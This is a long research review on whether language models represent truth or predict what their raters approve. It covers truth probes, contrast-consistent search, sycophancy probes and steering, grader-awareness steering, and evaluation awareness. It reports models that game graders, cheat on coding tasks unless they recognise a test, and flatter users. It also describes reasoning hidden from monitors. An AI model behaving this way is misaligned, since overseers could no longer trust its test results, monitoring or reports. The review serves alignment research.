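A dataset of uncontroversial facts and obvious falsehoods contains only true statements that people accept and false statements that people reject. A truth probe and an endorsement probe would therefore train on the same activations with the same labels, so they would be identical.

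Suppose such a probe reads activations made of two numbers. The first is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the second is 3 for an accepted statement and −3 for a rejected one. The statement about orders with refunds is then (1, 3), and the one about the printer is (−1, −3). The probe could separate these two statements using either number alone. Because the usual training method favors small weights and the second number varies more, the probe learns to weight the two numbers in the ratio 1 to 3.

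This probe's score is proportional to 1 − 9 = −8 for the true statement about how the program stores refunds, and to −1 + 9 = 8 for the false one about rounding. It misclassifies both, although it classified all its training data correctly. If the researchers add equal numbers of statements from the two missing cells, the second number no longer helps to predict truth, and its weight falls to zero.

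The crossed cells also need to match in topic and wording, or a probe could learn to recognize something like technical vocabulary instead. As with framing pairs, the endorsement labels should come from the raters who trained the model, and the statements should ideally include some on which those raters disagree with the public. The main experiments so far have used a named character, the user in the conversation or a historical era in place of those raters.

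### Models that make mistakes for Bob

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) tests whether a truth probe still works when a model gives somebody else's wrong answer. The researchers built 12 datasets and finetuned 96 models on them to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and make systematic errors when it named Bob. Bob is a little like a mistaken rater whose views the model has learned to reproduce.

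In Alice's prompts, the model is about to give the true answer, so a probe trained on them could learn to detect either the truth or the model's upcoming answer. The same ambiguity arises with the reporter, which might become a direct translator or a human simulator. The researchers then tested the probe on Bob's prompts, where the true answer and the model's answer differ. A probe that had learned to predict the model's output would mark Bob's errors as true.

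Probes in the middle layers usually kept tracking the truth, while probes in later layers were more likely to track the model's output. This makes sense because the later layers prepare the next word. An experimenter who probed only the last layer might therefore wrongly conclude that the model no longer represented the right answer.

The best method was a logistic regression probe, of the kind described above, applied to *contrast pairs*, which present the same question with each of two opposite answers. The probe uses the activations for both. It recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. For example, if the AUROC were 0.95 with Alice and 0.15 with Bob, recovering 89% of the gap would mean an AUROC of about 0.86 with Bob.

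When the researchers trained the probe on easy questions and tested it on harder ones, it recovered 75%. This test matters more for supervising capable models, since people can reliably label only the questions they can answer. The drop is moderate, but the harder questions still had known answers.

The experiment favors probes in one respect, because the models could already answer the questions before they learned to make mistakes on cue, and they still had to answer correctly for Alice. A model whose raters had rewarded the same misconception throughout training would be under less pressure to keep representing the truth. In the earlier result, however, truth became easier to read after training on a weak supervisor's labels, which is some evidence that such a model may represent it anyway.

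The 89% figure also applies only to the truth probe. To find a separate representation of approval, experimenters would need a probe for Bob's answer that works even when the prompt names Alice and the model answers correctly.

### Searching for truth without labels

Probes need correct labels, which nobody has for the questions where raters are most likely to be wrong. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method that doesn't need labels, called *contrast-consistent search* (CCS). It looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite values.

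The method turns each yes/no question into a contrast pair, with $x^+$ ending in "Yes" and $x^-$ in "No". It subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply read the last word. It then trains a probe of the usual form to reduce

$$L = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2,$$

averaged over all the questions. The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second penalizes indecision. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. For 0.5 and 0.5, the first term is zero but the second is 0.25.

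Swapping every "true" and "false" leaves the loss unchanged, so the method finds a dividing line but doesn't identify which side is true. In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever labeling was more accurate.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, and the models' own answers, corrected for bias toward one label, were right 67.2% of the time. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the CCS probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Starting with correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so the extra text may have confused UnifiedQA without making it imitate errors. The result therefore may not show that the probe kept tracking the truth while the model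 imitated false answers.

### What the search finds instead

Like the consistency checks on answers, this search can't distinguish the truth from a consistent mistake. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove that a probe can reach a loss of exactly zero by tracking any property that some questions have and others lack. If $h(q)$ is 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest, the probe needs only $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$. For the question "Does rounding cause the wrong totals?", a probe that reports the reviewers' belief gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0. A truth probe does the reverse. Both have zero loss, as would a probe for whether the question contains the letter k.

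The proof shows that such probes can exist, but not that training will find them. Whether it does depends on which feature is most prominent in the activations, so Farquhar and colleagues tested the effect of adding competing features. They report results mainly for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

First, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

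Next, they inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, again at random. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. CCS and two simpler methods, none of which uses labels, recovered Alice's opinion rather than the review. Because her opinion was random, the dataset contained all four combinations of review and opinion. A probe trained with correct labels could still read the review from the activations. Crossed data is therefore not enough without labels to determine which of the two differences the method learns.

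In the third experiment, Alice disliked capitalism and always answered questions about companies wrongly, but answered all other questions correctly. Alice had not yet answered the final question. When it was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, and the rest gave the right one. The probes differed only in their random starting weights. The two simpler methods mostly gave the right answer. The CCS probes that gave Alice's answer come closest to a human simulator, because the final question did not state Alice's view.

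Farquhar and colleagues caution that even these results don't prove that the probes detect Alice's beliefs. When Alice's opinion is in the prompt, a probe could just detect whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the word after "I think it is". They still expect better methods to have the same problem. Representing what many people and groups believe helps a model predict internet text, and adding more consistency rules would not single out the model's own view.

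*Unsupervised Elicitation*, a later paper by Wen, Ankner, Burns and colleagues, presents a method for training a model without human labels. The method performs about as well as training on human labels for common misconceptions, checking mathematics and judging which replies are helpful. Because the last task is about what people prefer, the method can bring out knowledge of either truth or approval, depending on the task. This is useful for training, but it doesn't show that the method would bring out truth rather than approval where the two conflict.

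### Agreement with the user

Recent work on sycophancy studies a narrower form of approval. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared giving in on facts with giving in on opinions. In the factual conversations, an assistant corrected a user's false claim, the user objected, and the assistant either stood by the correction or accepted the claim. In the opinion conversations, the assistant started out neutral, then either stayed neutral or endorsed the user's view. Probes learned to recognize the replies in which the assistant gave in.

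| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC, Gemma 3 12B | AUROC, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

In Gemma, a probe trained on one kind of conversation worked almost as well on the other. Opinions have no correct answer, so the signal the probes share can't be falsehood alone and may be something closer to giving in. In Llama, the representations of the two kinds were much more distinct. A finding about how one model represents approval may therefore not hold for another.

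The probes read the activations at the end of the reply, so they could also have detected what the model had just written, such as an apology. Baez and colleagues controlled for length and several other features but expect some differences to remain.

The factual conversations also lack two of the four cells, because the user is always wrong. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) adds cases where the user is right. It distinguishes *genuine agreement* with a correct claim from *sycophantic agreement* with a false one, and uses only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. According to Baez and colleagues, genuine agreement, sycophantic agreement, and praise for the user each have a separate direction in the activations. If the model represented only whether it was agreeing, the two kinds of agreement should look the same. This is good evidence that a model's activations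 can encode that the user is wrong while its answer agrees with the user.

Feedback may affect how closely a model's representations of truth and approval are connected. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares base models with their chat versions and finds that probes for sycophancy resemble other truth probes more in the base models. After chat training, models apparently represent agreeing with a mistaken user less like other ways of saying something false. That would fit a model that has learned to treat agreement separately from truth. But chat training includes much besides human ratings, so the comparison can't show that the ratings caused the change.

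Other studies examine where and when the user's opinion appears in the model. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) studies models that abandon a correct answer after the user objects, and finds linear signals of this in attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traces a stated opinion to a small number of heads in early layers, which carry it to the end of the prompt before the model retrieves an answer.

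The answer seems to become fixed later in reasoning models. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) gave four of these models science questions after conversations in which the user had suggested a wrong answer. In one conversation, a user whose grandmother's village had been destroyed by a tsunami suggested that plate boundaries cause tidal waves. For each sentence of the reasoning, Duszenko had the model continue 20 times from just before the sentence and 20 times from just after it. A sentence counted as a *sycophantic anchor* if including it lowered the share of correct answers by at least 50 percentage points.

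Probes distinguished these sentences from ones that had committed the model to the right answer, with an accuracy of 74% to 85%, compared with 50% for guessing. The sycophantic signal grew as the reasoning went on, and the prompt alone did not determine it. This is compatible with the findings of Chen and colleagues, since a model could represent the user's opinion early, while whether it follows that opinion could be determined only later. A probe at the end of the prompt might then detect the opinion but not whether the model will follow it.

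Some of this was detectable from the wording alone, because the word "user" appeared ten times as often in the sycophantic anchors. The probes did better than classifiers that used only the text, at least for the sentences with the largest effects. But the user was again always wrong, so the probes can't distinguish agreeing with the user from making a mistake.

### Falsehoods that an era believed

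The most explicit crossed design comes from a study of role-playing. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used 15 characters, including Charles Darwin and a generic Victorian spiritualist. For each character they had another model write 120 statements of each of several kinds, with these four at the center:

| | The character's era accepted it | The character's era rejected it or would have |
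|---|---|---|
| True today | Facts already known at the time | Later discoveries that the era would have denied |
| False today | Superseded theories, such as light traveling through an aether | False claims that people at the time would have recognized as false |

They trained a probe to separate the two kinds of false statement, and it was right 95.2% of the time. Its direction was almost perpendicular to that of their truth probe. The cosine similarity between them was −0.003 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular), no larger than for two random directions.

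Cosine similarity can be a poor guide to whether two probes measure the same thing. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* cites earlier work in which cosine similarity correlated only moderately (0.59) with how well a truth probe transferred to other tasks. The truth probe's scores are more direct evidence. They averaged 0.41 for truths accepted in the era, −1.10 for falsehoods accepted in the era and −0.97 for falsehoods rejected in the era, so acceptance did not raise the average score of false statements.

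These results show that a model can represent what some group believes separately from what a truth probe detects. They are weaker evidence that a model represents truth separately from the approval of present-day raters. Educated people today also reject the aether, so a probe for modern opinion would give these statements much the same scores as a probe for truth. To tell the two probes apart, researchers would need to test misconceptions that today's raters share.

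The 95.2% figure may also have a simpler explanation. Under the instructions, the false statements that people accepted at the time were to be real discarded theories, while the false statements they rejected were to include fabricated historical claims. The probe may partly detect ideas found in books on the history of science. If it detects endorsement, it should also separate truths that people accepted at the time from truths they rejected.

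Sturgeon and colleagues then tested whether the truth probe's scores change when a model plays a character. They trained Llama 3.3 70B in three ways and scaled the scores so that 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones.

| Training | Rise in the score of false claims | Defends them when challenged | Reasons from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper training on the character's worldview | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
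| Harmful advice that makes the model broadly misaligned | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first two rows concern beliefs of the character's era, and the third concerns other falsehoods, such as denials of historical atrocities. A model that had learned only to answer in character as Darwin did so convincingly, but its activations still represented Darwin's errors as mostly false. A model that predicts approval could likewise repeat its raters' misconceptions while internally representing them as mostly false.

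Deeper training also changed the truth probe's results. If feedback had the same effect on statements that raters get wrong, the model might come to represent the raters' misconceptions as true. It would then give the approved answer because it represents that answer as true, and the two probes would agree on the statements meant to separate them.

### Truth, belief and plausibility

A truth probe may thus read what a model believes instead of what is true. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, separated the two by collecting errors that a model could recognize. For example, a model asked to name a politician born in New York City might answer "Hillary Clinton" but contradict this when asked separately where Clinton was born. The three models they tested retracted at most about a quarter of such answers without prompting.

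Probes trained on right and wrong answers to general knowledge questions were poor at telling whether these answers were correct, but much better at predicting whether the model would retract them. Yang and Jia conclude that the probes detect a momentary belief, which can conflict with the answer the same model gives when asked directly. So if a truth probe scores an approved falsehood as true, the model may have believed it only while giving that answer, despite having the knowledge to reject it.

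A probe might also track plausibility instead of truth. True statements tend to fit together and to resemble text the model has seen, and Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may track coherence or likelihood. Common misconceptions are a hard test because they are plausible but false. When Farquhar and colleagues tried methods without labels on questions about misconceptions, accuracy on Chinchilla improved after they told the model to interpret each question literally. That instruction should not matter if the direction these methods found tracked only truth.

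Probes also do not always reveal much more than the model's output. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) concludes that they mostly do not. On science questions, a probe using a direction in the activations ranked right answers above wrong ones 69% of the time, compared with 58% for the probabilities the model gave the answers. Because the probe misranked almost a third of the pairs, a conflict between it and the model's answer is weak evidence that the model internally represented its answer as wrong.

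Even perfect probes would not show which representation the model acts on. A coding model that predicts approval may need to represent the fact that the four-line patch fails on other refunds, to predict whether the reviewer will notice. One that tracks what is good may need to represent the reviewers' belief that rounding is to blame, so that it can explain why its fix changes the refunds instead. Probes could easily read both kinds of information in both models, even though the first model submits the patch and the second submits the sixty-line fix.

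## Testing which internal representation drives behavior

To find out whether a model acts on a representation, researchers can *ablate* it, which means removing it from the activations, or steer the model along it. If $h$ is the list of activations and $v$ is a direction of length 1, then

$$h_{\text{ablated}} = h - (v^{\top}h)\,v, \qquad h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If $h$ is (3, 4) and $v$ is (1, 0), ablation gives (0, 4), and steering with a strength of 2 gives (5, 4).

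If behavior changes after ablation, the model was probably relying on the representation. Steering is weaker evidence because it shows only that the representation can influence behavior. The model may never activate the representation that strongly by itself.

Suppose the reviewer of the invoice fix tries only the order from the complaint, and researchers can edit what the coding model represents:

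| Edit | Goodness-tracking | Approval-prediction | Habit of short patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sixty-line fix | Four-line patch | Four-line patch |
| The patch works on every order | Four-line patch | Four-line patch | Four-line patch |
| The reviewer tries other refund orders | Sixty-line fix | Sixty-line fix | Four-line patch |

To make such edits, researchers first have to find the right representations and recognize what they stand for.

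### Two classifiers that always agree

In 2024, Samuel Marks, who later worked on the experiment with 52 planted errors, posed a problem about two classifiers that label statements as true or false. One goes by whether a statement is true, as far as the underlying model can tell, and the other by whether smart humans believe it. They give identical answers on every statement that people can check. Developers have to work out which will be more accurate on statements that people can't check. They can examine the activations, but they have no labeled examples on which the classifiers disagree.

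In an easier version of the problem, developers also have some of the disputed statements, but not the right answers to them. The tampering datasets fit this version because they include untrusted examples. In the harder version, developers have only the statements on which the classifiers agree, so comparing outputs cannot help them.

### A small case that researchers solved

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) solves a simple example of the harder version. The researchers trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, using the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The classifier could learn to recognize either profession or gender, because both fit the labels perfectly. On a balanced set that also included female professors and male nurses, its answers matched gender 87% of the time and profession only 62%.

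The researchers then corrected the classifier without using any labels from the balanced set:

1. They used sparse autoencoders to find the 67 features that contributed most to the classifier's accuracy on the original biographies.
2. A person interpreted each feature by looking at the texts on which it was most active and the words it made more likely. This person judged that 55 of the features had to do with gender and not profession.
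3. They ablated those 55 features.
4. They retrained the classifier on the original biographies, with the features still missing.

| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on correct labels for the balanced set | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

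The retrained classifier did about as well overall as one trained on the balanced set. This result depended on using features rather than neurons. People could interpret almost none of the neurons, and even when the researchers used the balanced labels to choose 55 neurons to ablate, profession accuracy reached only 75.5%.

One objection is that the researchers interpreted the features using general text, which probably mentions some male nurses, so the interpreter may have had information that the original biographies lacked. Marks replied that the biographies would probably have been enough, since some features were active only on female pronouns. Such a feature might respond to female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but that would be an odd thing for a model to learn.

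*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) later applied the method to a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, with a language model replacing the human interpreter. Researchers can also intervene earlier, during finetuning. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method that ablates labeled concepts at this stage so that the model cannot learn to rely on them. It also proposes a successor that finds the unwanted direction without labels.

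### Why truth and human belief are harder to separate

Marks expected the same method to fail on the original problem, where the interpreter would have to tell a feature for "true" from a feature for "true according to smart humans". Both would be active on the same statements wherever people judge correctly, so the interpreter would face the problem the method was supposed to solve. Where people are wrong, the interpreter might even choose the wrong feature. If everyone wrongly believes that rounding causes the errors in invoice totals, the feature for "true" would be inactive on that claim, and the interpreter might reject it as faulty.

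Cruder signs of approval are easier to recognize. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 project, examined a seven-billion-parameter reward model. Adding an apology and "you're right" to a correct answer raised its score. Ablating three features for such phrases lowered the score, but it stayed above the plain answer's, so other features must have contributed too.

Marks therefore suggested starting with cases where the unwanted reasoning involves something easy to recognize. In the diamond vault, a classifier that predicts the camera footage has to represent the cameras, while one that tracks the diamond may not need to. Researchers could test whether the answer depends on the camera features without first separating truth from belief. For the invoice fix, they could look for features that represent the reviewer and test whether ablating them changes the code. Some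 recent experiments do something similar with representations of users and graders.

### Steering a model away from giving in

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* tests whether the signals it identifies affect behavior. The researchers asked Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B factual questions, then objected to the answers. The table shows how often a correct first answer became incorrect after the objection.

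| Intervention | Gemma 3 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Steering selected attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Random direction in attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Steering the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Steering the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

The residual stream carries information from layer to layer, and the MLP layers transform it. In Gemma, probes of the residual stream detected sycophantic answers with up to 99.6% accuracy, and probes of the MLP layers with up to 97.3%. But steering along the directions those probes found did not make the model less sycophantic. A probe can therefore detect sycophancy accurately without identifying what controls the answer.

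The random direction, a control, lowered Llama's rate by nine points. That is about a third of the improvement from steering the attention heads, so some of that improvement may come simply from disturbing the model.

The researchers also steered Gemma along a truth direction from earlier work. This made its first and second answers more accurate, but it hardly changed how often the model abandoned a correct answer. Steering against sycophancy had nearly the opposite effect. So in this model, the tendency to give in was at least partly separate from whatever the truth direction controls.

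Steering against sycophancy can also make a model disagree when it shouldn't. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) asked Llama-3-8B to respond as a friend to both sides of each topic, such as "cats are better than dogs" and the reverse. Buchan counted a topic as sycophantic if the model usually agreed with both sides. Buchan then computed one direction from all the model's agreements and disagreements, and steered the model toward disagreement. Agreement on the sycophantic topics fell by 89%, but the model became 14% less likely to agree with well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round.

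The activations for sycophantic and factual agreement were clearly distinct, but the steering direction overlapped about equally with both. Buchan concludes that researchers may be able to detect a distinction in the activations without being able to control it through them, at least with this kind of intervention.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* had more success with directions computed from its crossed data. Steering Qwen3-30B along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behavior by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while rates of genuine agreement and praise changed by about one point at most. The effect remained selective after the researchers removed everything this direction shared with the directions for genuine agreement and praise. Crossing truth with agreement therefore seems to help with steering as well as probing, although the two studies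 used different models and tasks.

### Steering toward automated or human grading

The user in these experiments may not be the rater. A 2026 study, *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, changed how Qwen3.6-27B represented its grader. The researchers wrote 270 pairs of prompts that set the same task but described different grading, such as a script verifying the answer in one prompt and a human evaluating it in the other. They averaged the difference in activations at the end of the paired prompts, then added or subtracted this average at layer 36 while the model worked on other tasks.

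| Test | Toward automated grading | Toward human grading |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated office with chances to kill or leak secrets | More harmful | Less harmful |
| Simulated office with a chance to blackmail | Slightly less harmful | No clear change |
| Text adventure games | More killing and power-seeking, less deception | Less killing and power-seeking, more deception |
| Common misconceptions | Less accurate | More accurate with moderate steering |
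| Chess against an unbeatable engine | More thought about cheating, no clear rise in cheating | Much more fair play |
| Sycophancy tests | Same or less sycophantic | More sycophantic |

The researchers are less confident in the sycophancy results and in a coding test where the model unexpectedly cheated more when they steered it toward human grading.

Some of these results fit approval-prediction. A model that predicts approval should flatter more when it expects a human grader, because flattery is more likely to sway a person than a script. On questions about misconceptions, the model sometimes reasoned that a popular but false answer was probably the one a trivia test would mark as right. But a script that checks answers would not reward killing an employee, so the researchers suspect that the direction changes the model's personality more broadly. In a later discussion, one of them guessed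 that the effects come almost entirely from a "bag of misaligned heuristics" rather than from reasoning about the grader.

### Who grades and what is graded

A commenter noticed that the prompts varied two things at once. The script checked whether an answer was correct, while the human judged its overall quality. To separate these, the commenter wrote prompts for all four combinations of a machine (M) or human (H) grader who judges correctness (C) or quality (Q), and computed two directions from the average activations:

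$$\text{who grades} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(MC - HC) + (MQ - HQ)\big],$$
$$\text{what is graded} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(MC - MQ) + (HC - HQ)\big].$$

The "who grades" and "what is graded" contrasts add up to $MC - HQ$, the contrast in the original study. The original direction resembled both, with cosine similarities of 0.66 and 0.76 respectively. Its similarity to a contrast between ruthless and ethical instructions was only 0.02, so the prompts did not simply contain an implicit command to behave badly.

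The commenter removed the overlap between the two directions and steered with each. In each table cell, the first number is for steering toward a human grader or quality, and the second is for steering toward a machine or correctness. The last column shows the gap between how well answers satisfied a stated grading rule and how good they were in general. A larger gap means more gaming of the rule.

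| Direction | Kills | Leaks secrets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54%, 88% | 72%, 88% | 13, 23 |
| Who grades | 72%, 72% | 72%, 72% | 12, 23 |
| What is graded | 56%, 78% | 50%, 92% | 18, 15 |
| Random | 66%, 72% | 78%, 62% | 18, 17 |

Gaming the rule depended on who the grader was. A model might game a rule more for a machine because machines are easier to fool, which would fit approval-prediction. Harmful actions depended on what the grader judged, and it is harder to explain why expecting a check for correctness would make a model more willing to kill.

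Steering with the random direction changed the rate of leaking secrets by 16 points, as much as the original direction did but with the opposite sign. At three times the strength, the random direction changed that rate by 46 points. The original study's results for leaking are therefore weak evidence about graders, while its results for killing and gaming the rule differ more clearly from the control.

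The original researchers also tested a direction that contrasted human grading with no mention of a grader. Steering the model away from human grading along this direction did not make it more harmful in the office scenarios. They concluded that the harm came mostly from the idea of an automated grader, not from the absence of a human one. These results all come from one fairly small model, which seldom reasons explicitly about its grader.

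### Suppressing grader awareness in Claude

Anthropic did the reverse with a much more capable model, a version of the one released as Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The researchers compared the model's activations on a plain prompt about an assistant writing code with its activations on prompts that added a grader or described an assistant exploiting its AI judge. They then steered the model against the difference on coding tasks where they considered gaming the grader a high risk.

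The model showed fewer of the presentation habits already linked to this awareness, such as hedging. Its training reward for behavior also fell, and it fell most with the direction most specific to exploiting a judge. The model's representation of a grader had apparently been helping it earn reward.

This is some of the most direct evidence that a frontier model uses a representation of its grader to win approval. A lower reward could also mean that steering had damaged the model, but the researchers kept the steering weak enough that its output quality hardly suffered. They did not measure whether steering also changed the code, though the model's overall approach seemed much the same. They also tested a version that differed in important ways from the released model.

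In a separate experiment, the researchers edited the training prompts to look more like real use. The same habits became less common and the reward fell, but grader awareness fell only modestly, so something else in the prompts must also encourage these habits. The researchers did not try steering *toward* grader awareness to see whether the model would exploit its graders more.

### What an intervention can disturb

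Steering may put a model into a state that no real prompt would produce, so its behavior may not reflect how it normally makes decisions. In preliminary tests, the Qwen researchers found that rewording prompts to suggest automated grading had effects similar to those of steering, which makes their result less likely to be an artifact. A related Anthropic experiment on awareness of being tested gives reason for caution, because some control directions, derived from sentences such as one about a train arriving or leaving, affected misbehavior about as much as the directions under study.

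One direction can also mix several concepts. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) reports that steering against a reward-hacking direction made a model more likely to reject a hack, but also more likely to finish and submit its failing solution. If cheating drops after such steering, that might be partly because the model gave up sooner.

A representation can also drive cheating without being related to graders. *Breaking Bad* (2026) identifies a model's internal state when a task is going badly, without using examples of cheating, and finds that this state drives reward hacking. If steering against a grader direction reduces cheating, researchers still need to check that it didn't do so only by weakening this state.

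A more natural intervention for the invoice fix would be to run the model once with a hurried reviewer and once with a careful one, then copy the activations that represent the reviewer from the second run into the first. The model would at least have produced those activations itself. If it then submitted the sixty-line fix, its choice would depend on what it represented about the reviewer. Researchers would also need to copy activations that represent something irrelevant, such as the reviewer's name, and check that the model still submitted the patch.

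## How a model smarter than its raters would confound the tests

Most of the experiments so far depend on having some way to catch the rater's mistakes. For example, a programmer finds a bug that a reviewer missed, or an answer key shows that a small model mislabeled a question. As models become more capable, fewer people can find the mistakes that raters miss, and the models get better at identifying who is judging them.

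### The evaluator regress

Suppose the shop's invoices have another fault that nobody knows about. If staff issue two refunds on one order within the same second, the second overwrites the first. The hurried reviewer would never find this, and neither would the programmer who tries every kind of order. Researchers who want to know whether a coding model tracks what is good then face a regress:

1. They need cases where the reviewer approves of the wrong fix, and they find them by asking the programmer.
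2. A model that predicts the reviewer's approval gets these cases wrong, so the test exposes it.
3. A model that predicts the programmer's approval gets them all right, because the programmer's verdicts are the answer key.
4. To expose this second model, the researchers need cases where the programmer is wrong, and only someone who knows more can identify them.
5. If they find such a person, that person's verdicts become the new answer key, and a model that predicts them passes. If they find nobody, they can't take the test any further.

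A model that predicts the best evaluator available is therefore marked right on every case anyone can score. It even scores slightly higher than a model that tracks what is good. Suppose the reviewer gets 200 of 1,000 yes/no questions wrong, and the programmer gets only 10 wrong, all among those 200. If the programmer's verdicts are the answer key, a model that predicts the reviewer scores 81%, one that predicts the programmer scores 100%, and one that always gives the true answer scores 99%.

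The regress can sometimes be stopped, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. If the model explains how one refund overwrites another, the programmer can issue two at once and watch it happen. The regress is serious only where people can't follow the explanation either. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* says such a limit is likely even when AI systems debate each other to help people understand. It argues that readings from inside a model won't get around this limit in practice, because few people would take drastic measures if a probe indicated that an action would be disastrous but nobody could see how. That argument is about what convinces people, but an experimenter who can't confirm a probe's reading is in much the same position.

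A similar regress affects training. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reviews 197 proposals for training an honest reporter in the diamond-and-vault problem. Some involve training a model on a series of ever more careful evaluators, $H(1), H(2), \dots, H(N)$, in the hope that it generalizes to reporting the truth. The model might instead learn to predict some $H(M)$ who is more careful than anyone in the training data but still misses certain kinds of tampering. If predicting $H(M)$ is simpler and faster than reporting the truth, nothing in the training favors reporting the truth.

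AI assistants would make the evaluators better but might not end the series. The Alignment Research Center already assumes that a human simulator predicts people who have such help. It grants that this simulator might be too slow or complex to worry about, or might be right about everything. If it were right about everything, the difference between the hypotheses would no longer matter for factual questions.

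A model trained on the reviewer's ratings doesn't automatically predict the programmer's. It could learn to if developers switch to the best raters they can find, which they have strong reason to do. It could also start to during the test, if it infers that someone better informed is now rating it.

### Measurements of test recognition

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models before release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same work, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

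This awareness can develop quickly. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from showing almost none of it to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. Anthropic tries to measure whether models act on it by examining their activations. A judge model scores each transcript of an automated audit from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that the activations link awareness of a test to a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) collects these figures and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed behavior,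 or even in which direction.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a coding environment that tempts models to cheat and added one line to the prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary benchmark task with an exploitable flaw. We would expect this pattern from a model that behaves well when it recognizes a test of its behavior. But the post describes a couple of days' work, the 34% and 7% come from a single environment, and the added line might also have reminded the model what its developers care about.

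Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated didn't significantly change its success rate, but telling it a purpose for the test raised or lowered the rate substantially, depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong.

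So recognizing a test matters mainly because the model can then guess what the test rewards. A more capable model should guess better, so its test results would make it look better than it is by a wider margin. This is my extrapolation, and Hsu and Arnesen's results from six models don't establish it.

Finding out what a model suspects is also getting harder. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra could solve competition problems without writing out any work, including some that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous limit was about six minutes. Newer models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. A model that can reason this much without writing it down could also identify a test without mentioning it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and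 colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these results, concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected.

### What recognition does to each design

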